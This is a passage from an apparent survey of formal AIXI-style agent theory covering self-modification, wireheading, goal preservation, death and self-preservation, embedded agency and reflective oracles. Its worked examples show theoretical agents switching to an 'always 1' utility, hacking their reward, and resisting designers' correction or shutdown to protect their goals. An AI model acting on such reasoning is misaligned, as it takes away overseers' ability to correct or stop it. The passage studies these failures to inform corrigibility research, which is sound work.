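After any history, π* can't do better by handing over to another program π′. If it could, π′ would get strictly more than π* after at least one next percept. But after that percept, π* again picks the best of all pairs of actions and programs, including whichever pair π′ would pick, so no program can do strictly better. The agent therefore has no reason to change its utility function or its discounting.

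The agent can still improve its predictions because it learns from its history without changing its program. Hibbard also acknowledges that a real agent might add computing power, since the model leaves out the agent's physical implementation.

The proof assumes that the discount factor stays constant, that the environment cannot read or change the agent's program, and that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement. Hibbard defends the last assumption by asking why an agent would bother to change itself for no gain. However, when the agent considers a rewrite and no rewrite equally good, this assumption alone keeps it from modifying itself. An agent that has no idea that its code matters would be in this position with every rewrite.

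### Three ways to judge a modification

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, removed that assumption and compared agents that evaluate the future in different ways. In their model, every action has two parts. The first affects the world, as a chess move does. The second specifies either the policy or the utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. If it specifies the current one, the agent stays the same.

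There are always more policies than actions, so actions cannot name every possible policy. Computer programs are a natural choice of names for policies. Changing the utility function changes the policy indirectly, because the agent's next self will act on the new goal.

Self-modification here means a change to an agent's rule for choosing actions. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer modifies itself in this sense, because the damage changes that rule. A Q-learning program that updates its table of estimates is still following one fixed rule that maps histories to actions, since the updates are part of the rule.

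Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent. In each formula, h′ is the history after the next action and percept, γ is the discount factor, and V is the value of the steps after that:

- **Hedonistic:** value = E[ u_next(h′) + γ · V(h′, present policy) ]
- **Ignorant:** value = E[ u_now(h′) + γ · V(h′, present policy) ]
- **Realistic:** value = E[ u_now(h′) + γ · V(h′, next policy) ]

The hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant agent judges every step by its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions, even if it modifies itself. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it knows that the policy it adopts will choose its later actions.

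Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. Its utility function is the reward it receives, which depends on legal moves and wins. The agent discovers a bug that changes its utility function to "always 1" if it types a certain command instead of a move.

Suppose that γ is 0.9, that honest play earns an average of 0.6 per step, and that an agent with the new utility function would play carelessly and earn only 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the agent make one last honest move as it changes its utility function. If it stays honest forever, its value is

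0.6 · (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.6 · 10 = 6

The hedonistic agent expects a utility of 1 at every step after the switch, for a value of 10, so it switches. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing honestly whatever it does, so both options are worth 6. The realistic agent expects 0.6 for the present step and 0.1 for each later one:

0.6 + 0.1 · (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.6 + 0.1 · 9 = 1.5

It therefore refuses.

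| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching to "always 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps the goal |

By the designers' standard, switching is worth 1.5 for all three agents.

### What the theorems prove

The example illustrates three theorems. The first is that switching to the utility function "always 1" is optimal for every hedonistic agent. Utility is at most 1 per step, so no policy has a value above 1/(1 − γ), and an agent that always chooses this utility function reaches that maximum after any history.

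What the agent does next depends on details that Everitt and colleagues leave open. It might not care whether anyone shuts it down. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. They warn that designers may create a hedonistic agent if they build it to maximise its momentary utility at each step, as in reinforcement learning.

The second theorem is that an ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that act identically on the world but make different modifications at some step. This is because the modifications do not affect the percepts or the utility function, and the agent assumes that its present policy will choose every later action. An optimal ignorant agent may therefore adopt any policy, including one that wrecks the agent's own circuits.

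Everitt and colleagues note that agents whose designers assumed a strict separation between agent and environment are typically ignorant. AIXI is an example, since its formula is based on the assumption that the agent will always act to maximise expected reward, whatever happens to the computer that runs it.

In their third theorem, Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a successor policy that would act suboptimally after some possible percept. The agent could instead take the same action on the world and keep its original policy, which would do strictly better after that percept and at least as well after every other. Because the agent is assumed to give every percept a positive probability, keeping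 the original policy has a strictly higher expected value, so the agent rejects the successor. Any policy it does adopt therefore acts optimally at the next step, and the same reasoning applies to each later step.

This theorem improves on Hibbard's result because it covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. Hibbard showed only that some optimal policy does not modify itself, which is also true for ignorant agents. The theorem still allows harmless changes, such as a rewrite that makes the same choices with less computation. Designers do not need to penalize self-modification in the utility function, and such a penalty could also prevent useful rewrites.

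The guarantee covers only situations that actually arise, so a successor may contain terrible instructions for histories the agent will never reach. It also does not rule out tampering with the reward, so a realistic chess player could still hack the chess program to receive reward without winning.

Everitt and colleagues concede that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", because they measure performance by the quantity that these agents maximise. The other two theorems are more informative, because they show that a designer could easily write a slightly different formula and get an agent that destroys its own goal.

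### What goal preservation costs

A realistic agent protects its original utility function even if its designers wrote the wrong one. Suppose the designers of the chess player want to give it a different goal, and the agent expects to earn only 0.1 per step after the change, measured by its present goal. Accepting the correction is worth 1.5, as before. If the agent could block the correction by earning nothing for one step, blocking would be worth 0.9 · 6 = 5.4, so the agent would have a strong reason to do it. Everitt and colleagues do not model designers who intervene, but they expect the agent to resist correction for the same reason that it refuses to change itself.

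The theorem implies that an agent will not corrupt a good goal, but for the same reason, a bad goal is hard for people to repair. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it allows people to correct it.

Agents that learn what people want can have a similar problem. If learning replaces the utility function as evidence comes in, a realistic agent would rather stop learning, because each replacement looks like a loss under its current utility function. Hibbard describes a proposal by Daniel Dewey that avoids this conflict. The agent has a pool of possible utility functions and weights them by the evidence in its history. The weighting rule can be part of one fixed utility function, so the agent can learn more about what people want without changing its goal.

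Self-modification can also remove exploration. Thompson sampling makes an agent try actions that AIXI might never try, but the agent expects to lose reward by trying them. A realistic agent that could edit its code would therefore delete the sampling, even if one of those actions was the best.

### When other agents can see the change

The theorems assume that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent should have to learn this, as it learns everything else. Predicting a successor's behaviour is difficult, as the problems with Gödel machines show. The theorems also assume that the agent can make any modification at any time. Real agents can do less, but this assumption makes the guarantee for them stronger, because the agent in the theorems refuses harmful changes even when every change is available.

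Another assumption is that an agent's percepts do not depend on its self-modifications, so nobody else reacts to them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that an advanced agent might have a reason to change its goal if others could at least partly observe that goal, because the change could help it bargain, make credible promises or resist blackmail.

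Suppose a blackmailer threatens to destroy something worth 5 to an agent unless it pays 3. The blackmailer expects the agent to pay because it would rather lose 3 than 5. If the agent visibly adopts a utility function that ranks paying below every other outcome, the threat becomes pointless. If the new goal is otherwise the same as the old one, the change saves the agent 3 by its original standard. A realistic agent that understood this would change its goal.

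This shows that Omohundro's argument has exceptions when other agents respond to what they see. It is consistent with the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, which excludes such cases by assumption, and with Schmidhuber's rule that a new utility function must be better according to the old one. If the blackmailer could read the agent's policy, a policy of never paying would work equally well, so the agent might not need to change its goal.

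### Agents that make small mistakes

The guarantee for realistic agents also requires them to choose perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model to study agents with four kinds of imperfection. An agent may choose slightly suboptimal actions, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about the environment, or discount the future too heavily.

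For each imperfection, they calculated how much value the agent could lose, compared with the best it could still achieve from a given step on. They did not discount this loss back to the start of the agent's life. The table applies their formulas with γ = 0.9 and an error of ε = 0.01. With this γ, an agent can lose at most 10.

| Imperfection | Bound on the loss at step t | With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 |
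|---|---|---|
| Choices up to ε below the best value | the smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, rising to 10 by step 67 |
| Utility per step wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 at every step |
| Probabilities of percepts wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | about 1.65 at every step |

Of the three imperfections, only imperfect choice gets worse with time. It starts as the least harmful, but its bound grows tenfold about every 22 steps and is the largest of the three from step 50.

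The reason is discounting, which reduces a loss of δ at step t to γ^(t−1) · δ at step 1, so a terrible outcome in the distant future can count as a tiny mistake today. Suppose γ = 0.9, the agent can earn 1 at every step, and it considers a successor that will do nothing useful from step 67 on. Measured at step 67, the loss is all 10 of the points still available. Measured at step 1, it is 0.9^66 · 10, just under 0.01, so an agent whose choices may fall 0.01 short of the optimum can accept the successor.

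The bound holds on average over the possible percepts, but an unlucky agent can fail much sooner. Tětek and colleagues show this with an example that depends on the first percept. With γ and ε as before, suppose some first percept has a probability of 0.001. The agent may adopt a successor that earns nothing after that percept, which loses 9 points if the percept occurs. The expected loss is 0.009, which is within the agent's margin of error.

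Agents with a wrong utility function or wrong beliefs do not deteriorate in this way if they choose perfectly. They keep choosing the best action according to their almost correct knowledge, and reject any successor that would do worse by that standard. Their mistakes can be serious, but the ability to modify themselves does not make those mistakes worse.

The same applies to impatient agents, although impatience alone can lose an agent a lot of reward. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.99 but the agent uses 0.9. It can choose a reward of 1 on each of the next seven steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for seven steps and then 1 on every step forever. The agent values these options at about 5.2 and 4.8, so it takes the quick reward. With the correct discount factor, they are worth about 6.8 and 93.2.

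The contrast between agents that can modify themselves and agents that cannot depends on what one assumes about those that cannot. A fixed policy that stopped working at step 67 would also look almost perfect if judged at step 1. Tětek and colleagues assume that an agent without self-modification stays within ε of the best value in every situation it reaches, as it would if it planned afresh at each step. Such an agent would recognize at step 67 that doing nothing was a bad choice. Self-modification is dangerous because it can remove the planner that would have corrected the mistake.

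Tětek and colleagues analyse the worst case because it determines whether anyone can guarantee an agent's behaviour. They do not claim that every imperfect agent will decline this far or this fast, and an agent whose errors are random might choose a disastrous successor only rarely. The agents in their analysis also have no one to correct them, and the researchers take the results as a reason for much more research on corrigibility. Together with the 2016 results, this suggests that an agent that chooses imperfectly may need correction from outside but has a reason to resist it, since resisting would protect its goal.

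How serious the decline is also depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers care as little about the distant future as the agent does, they lose at most ε by their own standard. But if they added discounting only to make planning manageable, the agent may score almost perfectly by its formula and still ruin the future they care about. A discount factor closer to 1 delays the problem. At 0.99, with the same error of 0.01, the bound takes about 917 steps to reach its maximum, which is now 100.

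Tětek and colleagues ask whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself. This knowledge would not necessarily help in their model, because the agent could make the same errors when reasoning about its own reliability. They suggest studying agents that can assess their own reliability more accurately than they can predict the rest of their future.

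## Death and self-preservation in the formalism (2016 to 2025)

Ring and Orseau had to extend the framework so that an agent could die, which happens in their model when other code replaces it. Martin, Everitt and Hutter argued in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that AIXI's formula already contained death. Some programs in the universal mixture stop producing percepts, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than one. Martin and colleagues interpreted the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die.

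Earlier answers were informal. In 2012, Hutter guessed that AIXI would probably kill itself if its upbringing had led it to expect maximal reward forever after death, and probably would not if it expected minimal reward. He left open whether an agent can learn self-preservation or needs some of it from the start.

### Missing probability as death

After a history h and an action a, the chance of death under a hypothesis ν is

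L(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | h, a)

If the possible percepts have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the remaining 0.1 is the chance of death. This reading suits the framework because a policy chooses each action based on a history that ends with a percept. If no percept arrives, the agent cannot choose another action and the interaction stops.

A more familiar way to model death is as a state that the agent can never leave, in which it receives the same percept forever. Martin and colleagues prove that this model is equivalent to the missing-probability model for an agent that maximises value, provided that the reward in the death state is 0. The conversion assigns the missing probability to an added "death percept", which then repeats forever. The new futures add nothing to the expected reward, so every policy keeps its value.

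Suppose an agent survives each step with probability 0.9, earns a reward of 0.6 if it survives, and discounts future rewards by γ = 0.9. Its value V satisfies V = 0.9 · (0.6 + 0.9V), which gives about 2.8, compared with 6 for an immortal agent. Adding an explicit death state with reward 0 only adds the term 0.1 · 0 to this equation, so V stays the same. The agent therefore acts as if death had a reward of 0, although its original formula includes no reward for death.

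This equivalence uses the recursive definition of value. Hutter's original definition counts only futures that never end, and Leike and Hutter show that this can make an agent give up nearly all the available reward to keep the environment from ending. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward, say 0.001, and nothing afterwards, but the environment continues. Under the original definition the first action has value 0, so the agent chooses the second.

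### Subtracting 1 from every reward

Adding the same number to every reward does not change an immortal agent's decisions. If one policy earns 0.6 per step and another earns 0.3, subtracting 1 gives −0.4 and −0.7, and the first is still better. But if the agent can die, the subtraction applies only to the steps it lives through. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, living forever at 0.6 per step is worth 6 and death is worth 0, so the agent avoids death. After the subtraction, living forever is worth −4 and death is still worth 0, so the agent seeks death.

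Adding c to every reward raises a policy's expected return by c times the discounted number of steps the agent expects to live. For an immortal agent, that number is the same under every policy. For a mortal agent, it is larger under safer policies, so a positive c rewards survival and a negative c penalizes it. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number has no such effect, because a reward of zero stays zero.

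Martin and colleagues consider an agent that already knows its environment and prove what it does in the two extreme cases. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

Positive rewards do not make an agent cautious about smaller risks. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can earn 0.6 per step in safety, or 1 per step with a 5 percent chance of dying before each reward. The safe option is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9), or 6, and the dangerous option is worth 0.95/(1 − 0.855), or about 6.6. The agent therefore chooses the dangerous option, although it can then expect to live for only about 20 steps.

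Martin and colleagues suggest using the reversal as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. Unlike other proposed tripwires, this one doesn't require designers to specify a forbidden condition, which a clever agent might get around. But Martin and colleagues concede that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to die is a hard design problem. The device also fails if the agent expects a broken sensor to keep reporting a reward of −1 after its destruction. Death would then have a value of −10, and the agent would prefer to stay alive, which has a value of −4.

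### What survival teaches the agent

AIXI has to estimate its chance of death from experience that includes only survival. Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 at each step. AIXI's mixture also contains a safe version of this environment, which produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills. If the safe version's program is ten bits longer, the odds start at 1,024 to 1 in favour of the dangerous version. Each step the agent survives multiplies these odds by 0.9, so after 66 steps the safe version is more probable. Nothing the agent observes can raise the odds again, because only its death would favour the dangerous version.

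Martin and colleagues prove that the odds AIXI assigns to a risky environment over its safe counterpart never rise, and that its estimate of its chance of death, given the actions it actually takes, falls to zero whatever the true chance is. The more danger AIXI survives, the more its behaviour differs from that of an agent that knows the risk.

Surviving 66 steps is strong evidence of safety, and in the example only about one agent in a thousand survives long enough to be misled by it. But anyone who studied only the survivors would find all of them overconfident.

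The result does not cover actions that AIXI avoids. If AIXI can either stay safely where it is or jump off a cliff, it never jumps, and staying provides no evidence about jumping. It can become certain that it will live forever while still believing that a jump would kill it.

An agent that is certain to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment has to explore enough that it cannot leave such a belief untested. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study these agents in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, assuming that the true environment offers no way to collect nearly maximal reward forever. Any given event, including the agent's destruction, then either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the agent to bring about.

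This happens because the agent has to keep trying everything. If each attempt at something dangerous has a 1 percent chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1 percent. It survives only if the opportunities to destroy itself disappear. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent with no means of destroying itself would have lost many of its other abilities too. They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs the mentor's help.

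### Missing probability as ignorance

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, December 2025) suggests that a program that stops may simply make no further predictions, rather than predict the agent's death. No algorithm can filter out the programs that stop, so their presence in the mixture doesn't reflect an expectation that the world will end. A program stuck in a loop prints nothing more even if the robot it describes is safe, while a program that simulates a robot's fall from a cliff might print the black image from the robot's broken camera forever. Cole Wyeth writes in a post about the paper, *AIXI with general utility functions*, that the death interpretation lacks sufficient justification.

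Wyeth and Hutter treat the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. They use imprecise probability, which represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) defines the lower expectation of a bet as its smallest expected value across the distributions in the set.

Suppose a semimeasure assigns probability 1/2 to the next symbol being 1 and 1/4 to its being 0, leaving 1/4 unassigned. A bet pays 10 for a 1 and 2 for a 0. The unassigned quarter could belong to either symbol, so the probability of a 1 lies between 1/2 and 3/4, and the expected payout lies between 6 (the lower expectation) and 8.

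The Choquet integral gives the same answer directly from the semimeasure. For a payout f that is never negative, it is

∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ b) db

which adds up the payout in layers and weights each layer by the probability of reaching it. Both symbols pay at least 2, so the first 2 count in full. Only a 1 pays the other 8, and its assigned probability is 1/2. The total is 2 · 1 + 8 · ½ = 6.

If the missing quarter means death, the bet is worth 10 · ½ + 2 · ¼ + 0 · ¼ = 5.5. This reading assigns the missing quarter a payout of 0, while the Choquet integral assigns it the bet's worst payout. If both payouts fall by 10, the Choquet value falls by 10, to −4, but the value under the death reading falls by only 7.5, to −2.

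The ignorance reading therefore removes the reward-shift reversal. The table compares living forever with an action after which every hypothesis stops, with γ = 0.9:

| Possible rewards | Living forever | Certain stop, read as death | Certain stop, read as ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1, living earns 0.6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 to 0, living earns −0.4 | −4 | 0 | −10 |

Under the ignorance reading, living is better by 6 in both rows.

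Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings agree when 0 is the lowest possible reward, as it usually is for AIXI. They can disagree when every reward is positive. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before it pays. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t). Always taking action 1 is worth 1. Under the death reading, always taking action 2 is worth

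2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

so the agent plays safe. Under the ignorance reading, the agent counts on at least the lowest reward, 1, at every step, even after the predictions stop. Action 2 is then worth 1 + (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 4/3, so the agent takes the risk. That is sensible if the gap is only a defect in the agent's predictions, but if the danger is real, the agent will probably be dead within two steps.

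Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance does not by itself require pessimism either. One could instead rescale the probabilities to add up to one, which would make the bet worth about 7.3. Some researchers want worst-case planning for its own sake. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses a related method that also ranks choices by their lowest expected value.

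### AIXI with any continuous utility function

The choice of reading matters more when the agent has a utility function over whole histories instead of rewards, because unfinished histories then need utilities too. Under the death reading, designers can choose these utilities freely. Under the ignorance reading, an unfinished history has the utility of its worst possible continuation. Designers can therefore rank death above the worst possible life only under the death reading.

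Wyeth and Hutter define the value of a policy as the expected utility of its history, which may be finite or infinite. The probability of a finite history is the probability that the interaction produces that history and then stops. Their version of AIXI picks the policy with the highest value under the universal mixture, and its environments need not send rewards.

Some utility functions have no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t has utility 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 10 has utility 0.9 and pressing at step 100 has utility 0.99, so pressing one step later is always better, but never pressing has utility 0.

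An optimal policy always exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning that as more of any infinite history is read, the range of utilities still possible narrows to the utility of that history. A discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1 is continuous. With γ = 0.9, for example, rewards after step 66 can change the total by less than 0.01. The utility function in the button example is not continuous, because however long the agent has waited, the final utility could still be 0 or almost 1. Any sequence of better and better policies has a subsequence that converges to a single policy, and continuity ensures that this policy's value is the limit of theirs.

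Continuity also limits how an agent can value its own survival. A utility of 1 for never dying and 0 for dying at any time is not continuous, because both outcomes remain possible after any finite number of steps. Under the death reading, a continuous utility function must make a sufficiently late death almost as good as no death.

If a program can approximate a continuous, non-negative utility function from below, then under the ignorance reading a program can also approximate the best achievable value from below. Running the hypotheses for longer can only reveal more predictions, and each one replaces a worst case with something at least as good. This can fail under the death reading. With negative rewards, for example, the value falls when a program turns out to continue. Approximation from below is useful for AIXItl, whose programs must provably never overestimate their reward, but it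 does not improve Leike and Hutter's result that a nearly optimal AIXI is computable in the limit.

Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions depend only on actions and percepts, so their agent could still gain from a delusion box. Alex Mennen had noted the same problem with an earlier version, in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012).

### Does every intelligent agent want to survive?

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay switched on, since it plays no chess when it is off. Whether this follows depends on the value the robot assigns to being off. Suppose one robot gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, while another gets 0 for a win and −1 for a loss. Both try to win every game. If each wins 60 percent of its games, the first expects 0.6 per game and the second expects −0.4. If being off counts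 as 0, the first robot resists being switched off, while the second prefers to be off.

A weaker claim is that most goals favour survival. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alex Turner and colleagues, proves a version of this for agents that can be shut down. Suppose a patient agent can end up in any of three lasting situations if it stays on, but only one if it is off. If each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, staying on is best for three quarters of reward functions. Adding the same amount to every reward does not change this result, because being off has a reward too. But designers do not choose reward functions at random, and Turner and colleagues caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

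Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent will not necessarily pursue something that would help with one of its goals. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. AIXI has a single utility function that already includes everything it cares about, so whether the objection applies to AIXI depends on what that function contains. An agent that gave enough weight to people's wishes could accept shutdown when they asked for it.

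Elliott Thornley reached a similar two-sided result without semimeasures. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Thornley considers an agent that can prevent people from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it itself. Under six assumptions, the agent prevents the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on, and presses the button if it prefers what it expects after shutdown. Some proposed solutions reject one of these assumptions, that the agent does not care about interfering with the button as such.

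If Thornley's assumptions hold, an agent can be neutral about shutdown only if it values shutting down and staying on equally. Choosing the right zero point for the rewards could make the two values equal at one moment, but an agent that learns, as AIXI does, would stop being neutral as soon as new evidence changed how much reward it expected from staying on.

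## Agents that are part of the world they act on (2012 to 2026)

AIXI's model of the world does not include the machine that runs AIXI, so researchers had to add delusion boxes and editable code to the framework by hand to study them. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect to find themselves inside the game.

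Part of the problem is that AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and its choices are harder to compute than anything those programs can produce. Its hypotheses therefore don't include any world that contains AIXI or a second agent just like it.

AIXI's formula also gives each program the agent's actions as input and has it predict only the percepts, so a program gains no weight for explaining why the agent acted as it did. Because the formula takes a maximum at every future step, AIXI assumes that it will choose all its later actions, as the ignorant agents do in the 2016 model of self-modification.

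Suppose a robot has 100 steps left and earns 0.6 per step for sorting parcels. It could instead divert power from the fan that cools its processor, which earns 1 for a single step. The processor then melts, and the motors receive the signal "left" at every later step, which earns nothing. The true totals are 60 for sorting and 1 for diverting the power. But everything the robot has seen fits the rule that sorting earns 0.6, and AIXI assumes that it will choose the later actions. It therefore values the diversion at

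1 + 99 · 0.6 = 60.4

and melts its own processor.

One of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that correctly predicts that all rewards after the diversion are 0, whatever the actions. This program describes the loss without describing a processor. AIXI still diverts the power if this program is at least eight bits longer than the simple rule. Earlier experience cannot change the odds between them, because both programs predict the same percepts until the processor melts. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, warn that an agent may take very large risks if it does not recognise that something could alter its computer or memory.

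### Letting the environment compute the agent

Orseau and Ring wanted a definition of intelligence for agents that the environment can modify, destroy and limit. They began with bounded optimality, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in 1995. Russell fixed a computer and asked which program running on it would do best. This accounts for limited time and memory, but the computer is still outside the world.

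Orseau and Ring moved the agent into the environment in two stages. They first let the environment rewrite the agent's code and memory, as in their earlier work on mortality, while an infinitely fast computer outside the environment still ran the code. They then removed that computer, so that the environment carries out every step of the agent's computation. The agent no longer needs separate channels for actions and percepts, since the environment can read and write its memory directly.

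Let π₁ be the program that the designers write into the agent's memory at the start, and let π₂, π₃ and so on be whatever that memory contains at later steps. The best agent is

π* = the program π₁ of at most l bits with the highest V(π₁)

V(π₁…πₜ) = Σ_{πₜ₊₁} ρ(πₜ₊₁ | π₁…πₜ) · [γₜ₊₁ · u(π₁…πₜ₊₁) + V(π₁…πₜ₊₁)]

Here ρ is the designers' best estimate of how the universe behaves, u is the utility function and γₜ₊₁ is the weight of step t + 1. AIXI's formula alternates between sums and maxima, but this one has a single maximum, at the beginning, and physics determines what happens afterwards. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the programmers make a genuine choice, and add that the programmers are part of the environment too.

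The limit l is necessary because the best starting program might otherwise be infinitely long. It applies only to the first step, so the agent can later grow if the environment has room. No separate limit on computing time is needed, because the environment determines how much the agent can compute.

Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and change according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The designers fill in a square of cells, and the rest of the grid can start in any state. With a square of 100 by 100 cells, l is 10,000 bits, so there are 2^10,000 possible agents. One small pattern inside the square is the agent's "heart", and utility is 1 for as long as it survives. Gliders, which are patterns that travel across the grid, can arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best starting square is the one whose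 heart has the longest expected survival, and an agent may have to detect and dodge gliders to achieve this.

### What happens to the intelligence score

Legg and Hutter's Υ is a policy's average performance over all computable environments, whereas V(π₁) rates a string of bits in one starting position, for one goal and under one estimate of the universe. A program that scores well in one part of the grid might score badly in another where more gliders arrive.

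An agent can also score highly without being intelligent. In the Game of Life, a block of two by two live cells never changes if nothing touches it. If the heart is such a block and no gliders ever arrive, a square containing only the heart has the maximum score. Intelligence helps only to the extent that ρ makes the world difficult. The formula is therefore better suited to deciding what designers should build than to measuring how intelligent an agent is. Orseau and Ring say that deciding what to build was their main motivation.

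No agent can do well in every environment. An environment that contains an agent's code can identify that agent, give it a reward of 0 forever and give every other agent a reward of 1.

The framework allows questions that AIXI's does not, such as where the agent ends and what would count as its death. The agent's boundary may blur after the first step, because the pattern can drift away from its original cells or merge with other patterns. The agent does not have to reason about itself, because the formula compares whole programs by their results, and the best program includes as much self-knowledge as is useful.

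Orseau and Ring concede that people know far too little about ρ to solve the equation. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the equation seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. It specifies the best program without indicating what that program would do.

### Joint AIXI and its proven failure

Wyeth and Hutter studied a much smaller change to AIXI. Their agent, Joint AIXI, uses Solomonoff's method to predict the entire sequence of actions and percepts, as if one program had produced both. It then chooses the actions with the highest predicted reward. Researchers had usually assumed this obvious design would fail, but nobody had proved it.

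In Joint AIXI, the agent's own actions are evidence. Suppose two programs have equal weight and differ only in their predictions about the agent. One gives a 90 percent chance that the agent goes left, and the other gives 10 percent. If the agent goes left, the first program then has 90 percent of their combined weight. AIXI's weights would not change, because its programs do not predict actions.

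The proof of failure uses a simple environment in which the reward always equals the action, which is either 0 or 1. AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequence of actions, the probability that Joint AIXI's model assigns to the whole run of correct rewards falls to zero. They derive this from a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about sequences in which every second bit copies the one before it. For some of these sequences, Solomonoff's predictor never becomes permanently confident about the copied bits, although a person would soon see the pattern.

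However, no program can compute such a sequence, and the proof uses actions selected to be harmful. Joint AIXI would choose its own actions, and nobody knows whether it would produce a harmful sequence. Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as adversarial because Joint AIXI, like AIXI, is outside the class of processes it can learn to predict.

Wyeth and Hutter also prove that the model learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions are, if one rescales its predictions at each step so that they add up to one. Together, the two results show that the original model fails because it keeps assigning some probability to no further symbol appearing, not because it keeps expecting the wrong reward. Some researchers interpret this missing probability as death. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that rescaling would also be enough for environments that involve chance, but this remains open.

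Their paper therefore confirms only one of the failures that people attribute to AIXI-like agents, and only for Joint AIXI under hostile conditions. It contains no theorem about agents that damage their own hardware.

### The grain-of-truth problem

An agent that cannot represent an equal has another problem when it meets one. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever and use Bayes' rule to learn each other's strategies. They proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, as long as each player's prior gives a positive probability, however small, to the others' actual strategies. They called this probability a grain of truth.

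Finding a prior with this property is hard because each player's best strategy depends on what it believes about the others. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, with rewards such as these:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.6 | 0 |
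| Defect | 1 | 0.2 |

Suppose each player believes the other will cooperate until some unknown step, or until someone defects, and will then defect forever. The best reply is a strategy of the same kind, which cooperates until the other player seems about to defect and then defects first. Both players therefore have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

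Adding one more strategy, tit-for-tat, breaks this arrangement. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The best reply to the larger set of strategies is no longer in the set, so two players who reason well would each do something that the other had considered impossible.

AIXI has the same problem on a larger scale. If two AIXI agents interact, each is harder to compute than any hypothesis in the other's class. Adding AIXI to the class would not normally help, because the best policy for the larger class is usually harder to compute than anything in it. For 22 years after Kalai and Lehrer's paper, researchers knew only small examples of classes that avoid this regress.

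### Reflective oracles

The solution came from the reflective oracle, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described in 2015. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary component that a program can consult for answers it could not compute. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a program T outputs 1 on input x with a probability above a number p.

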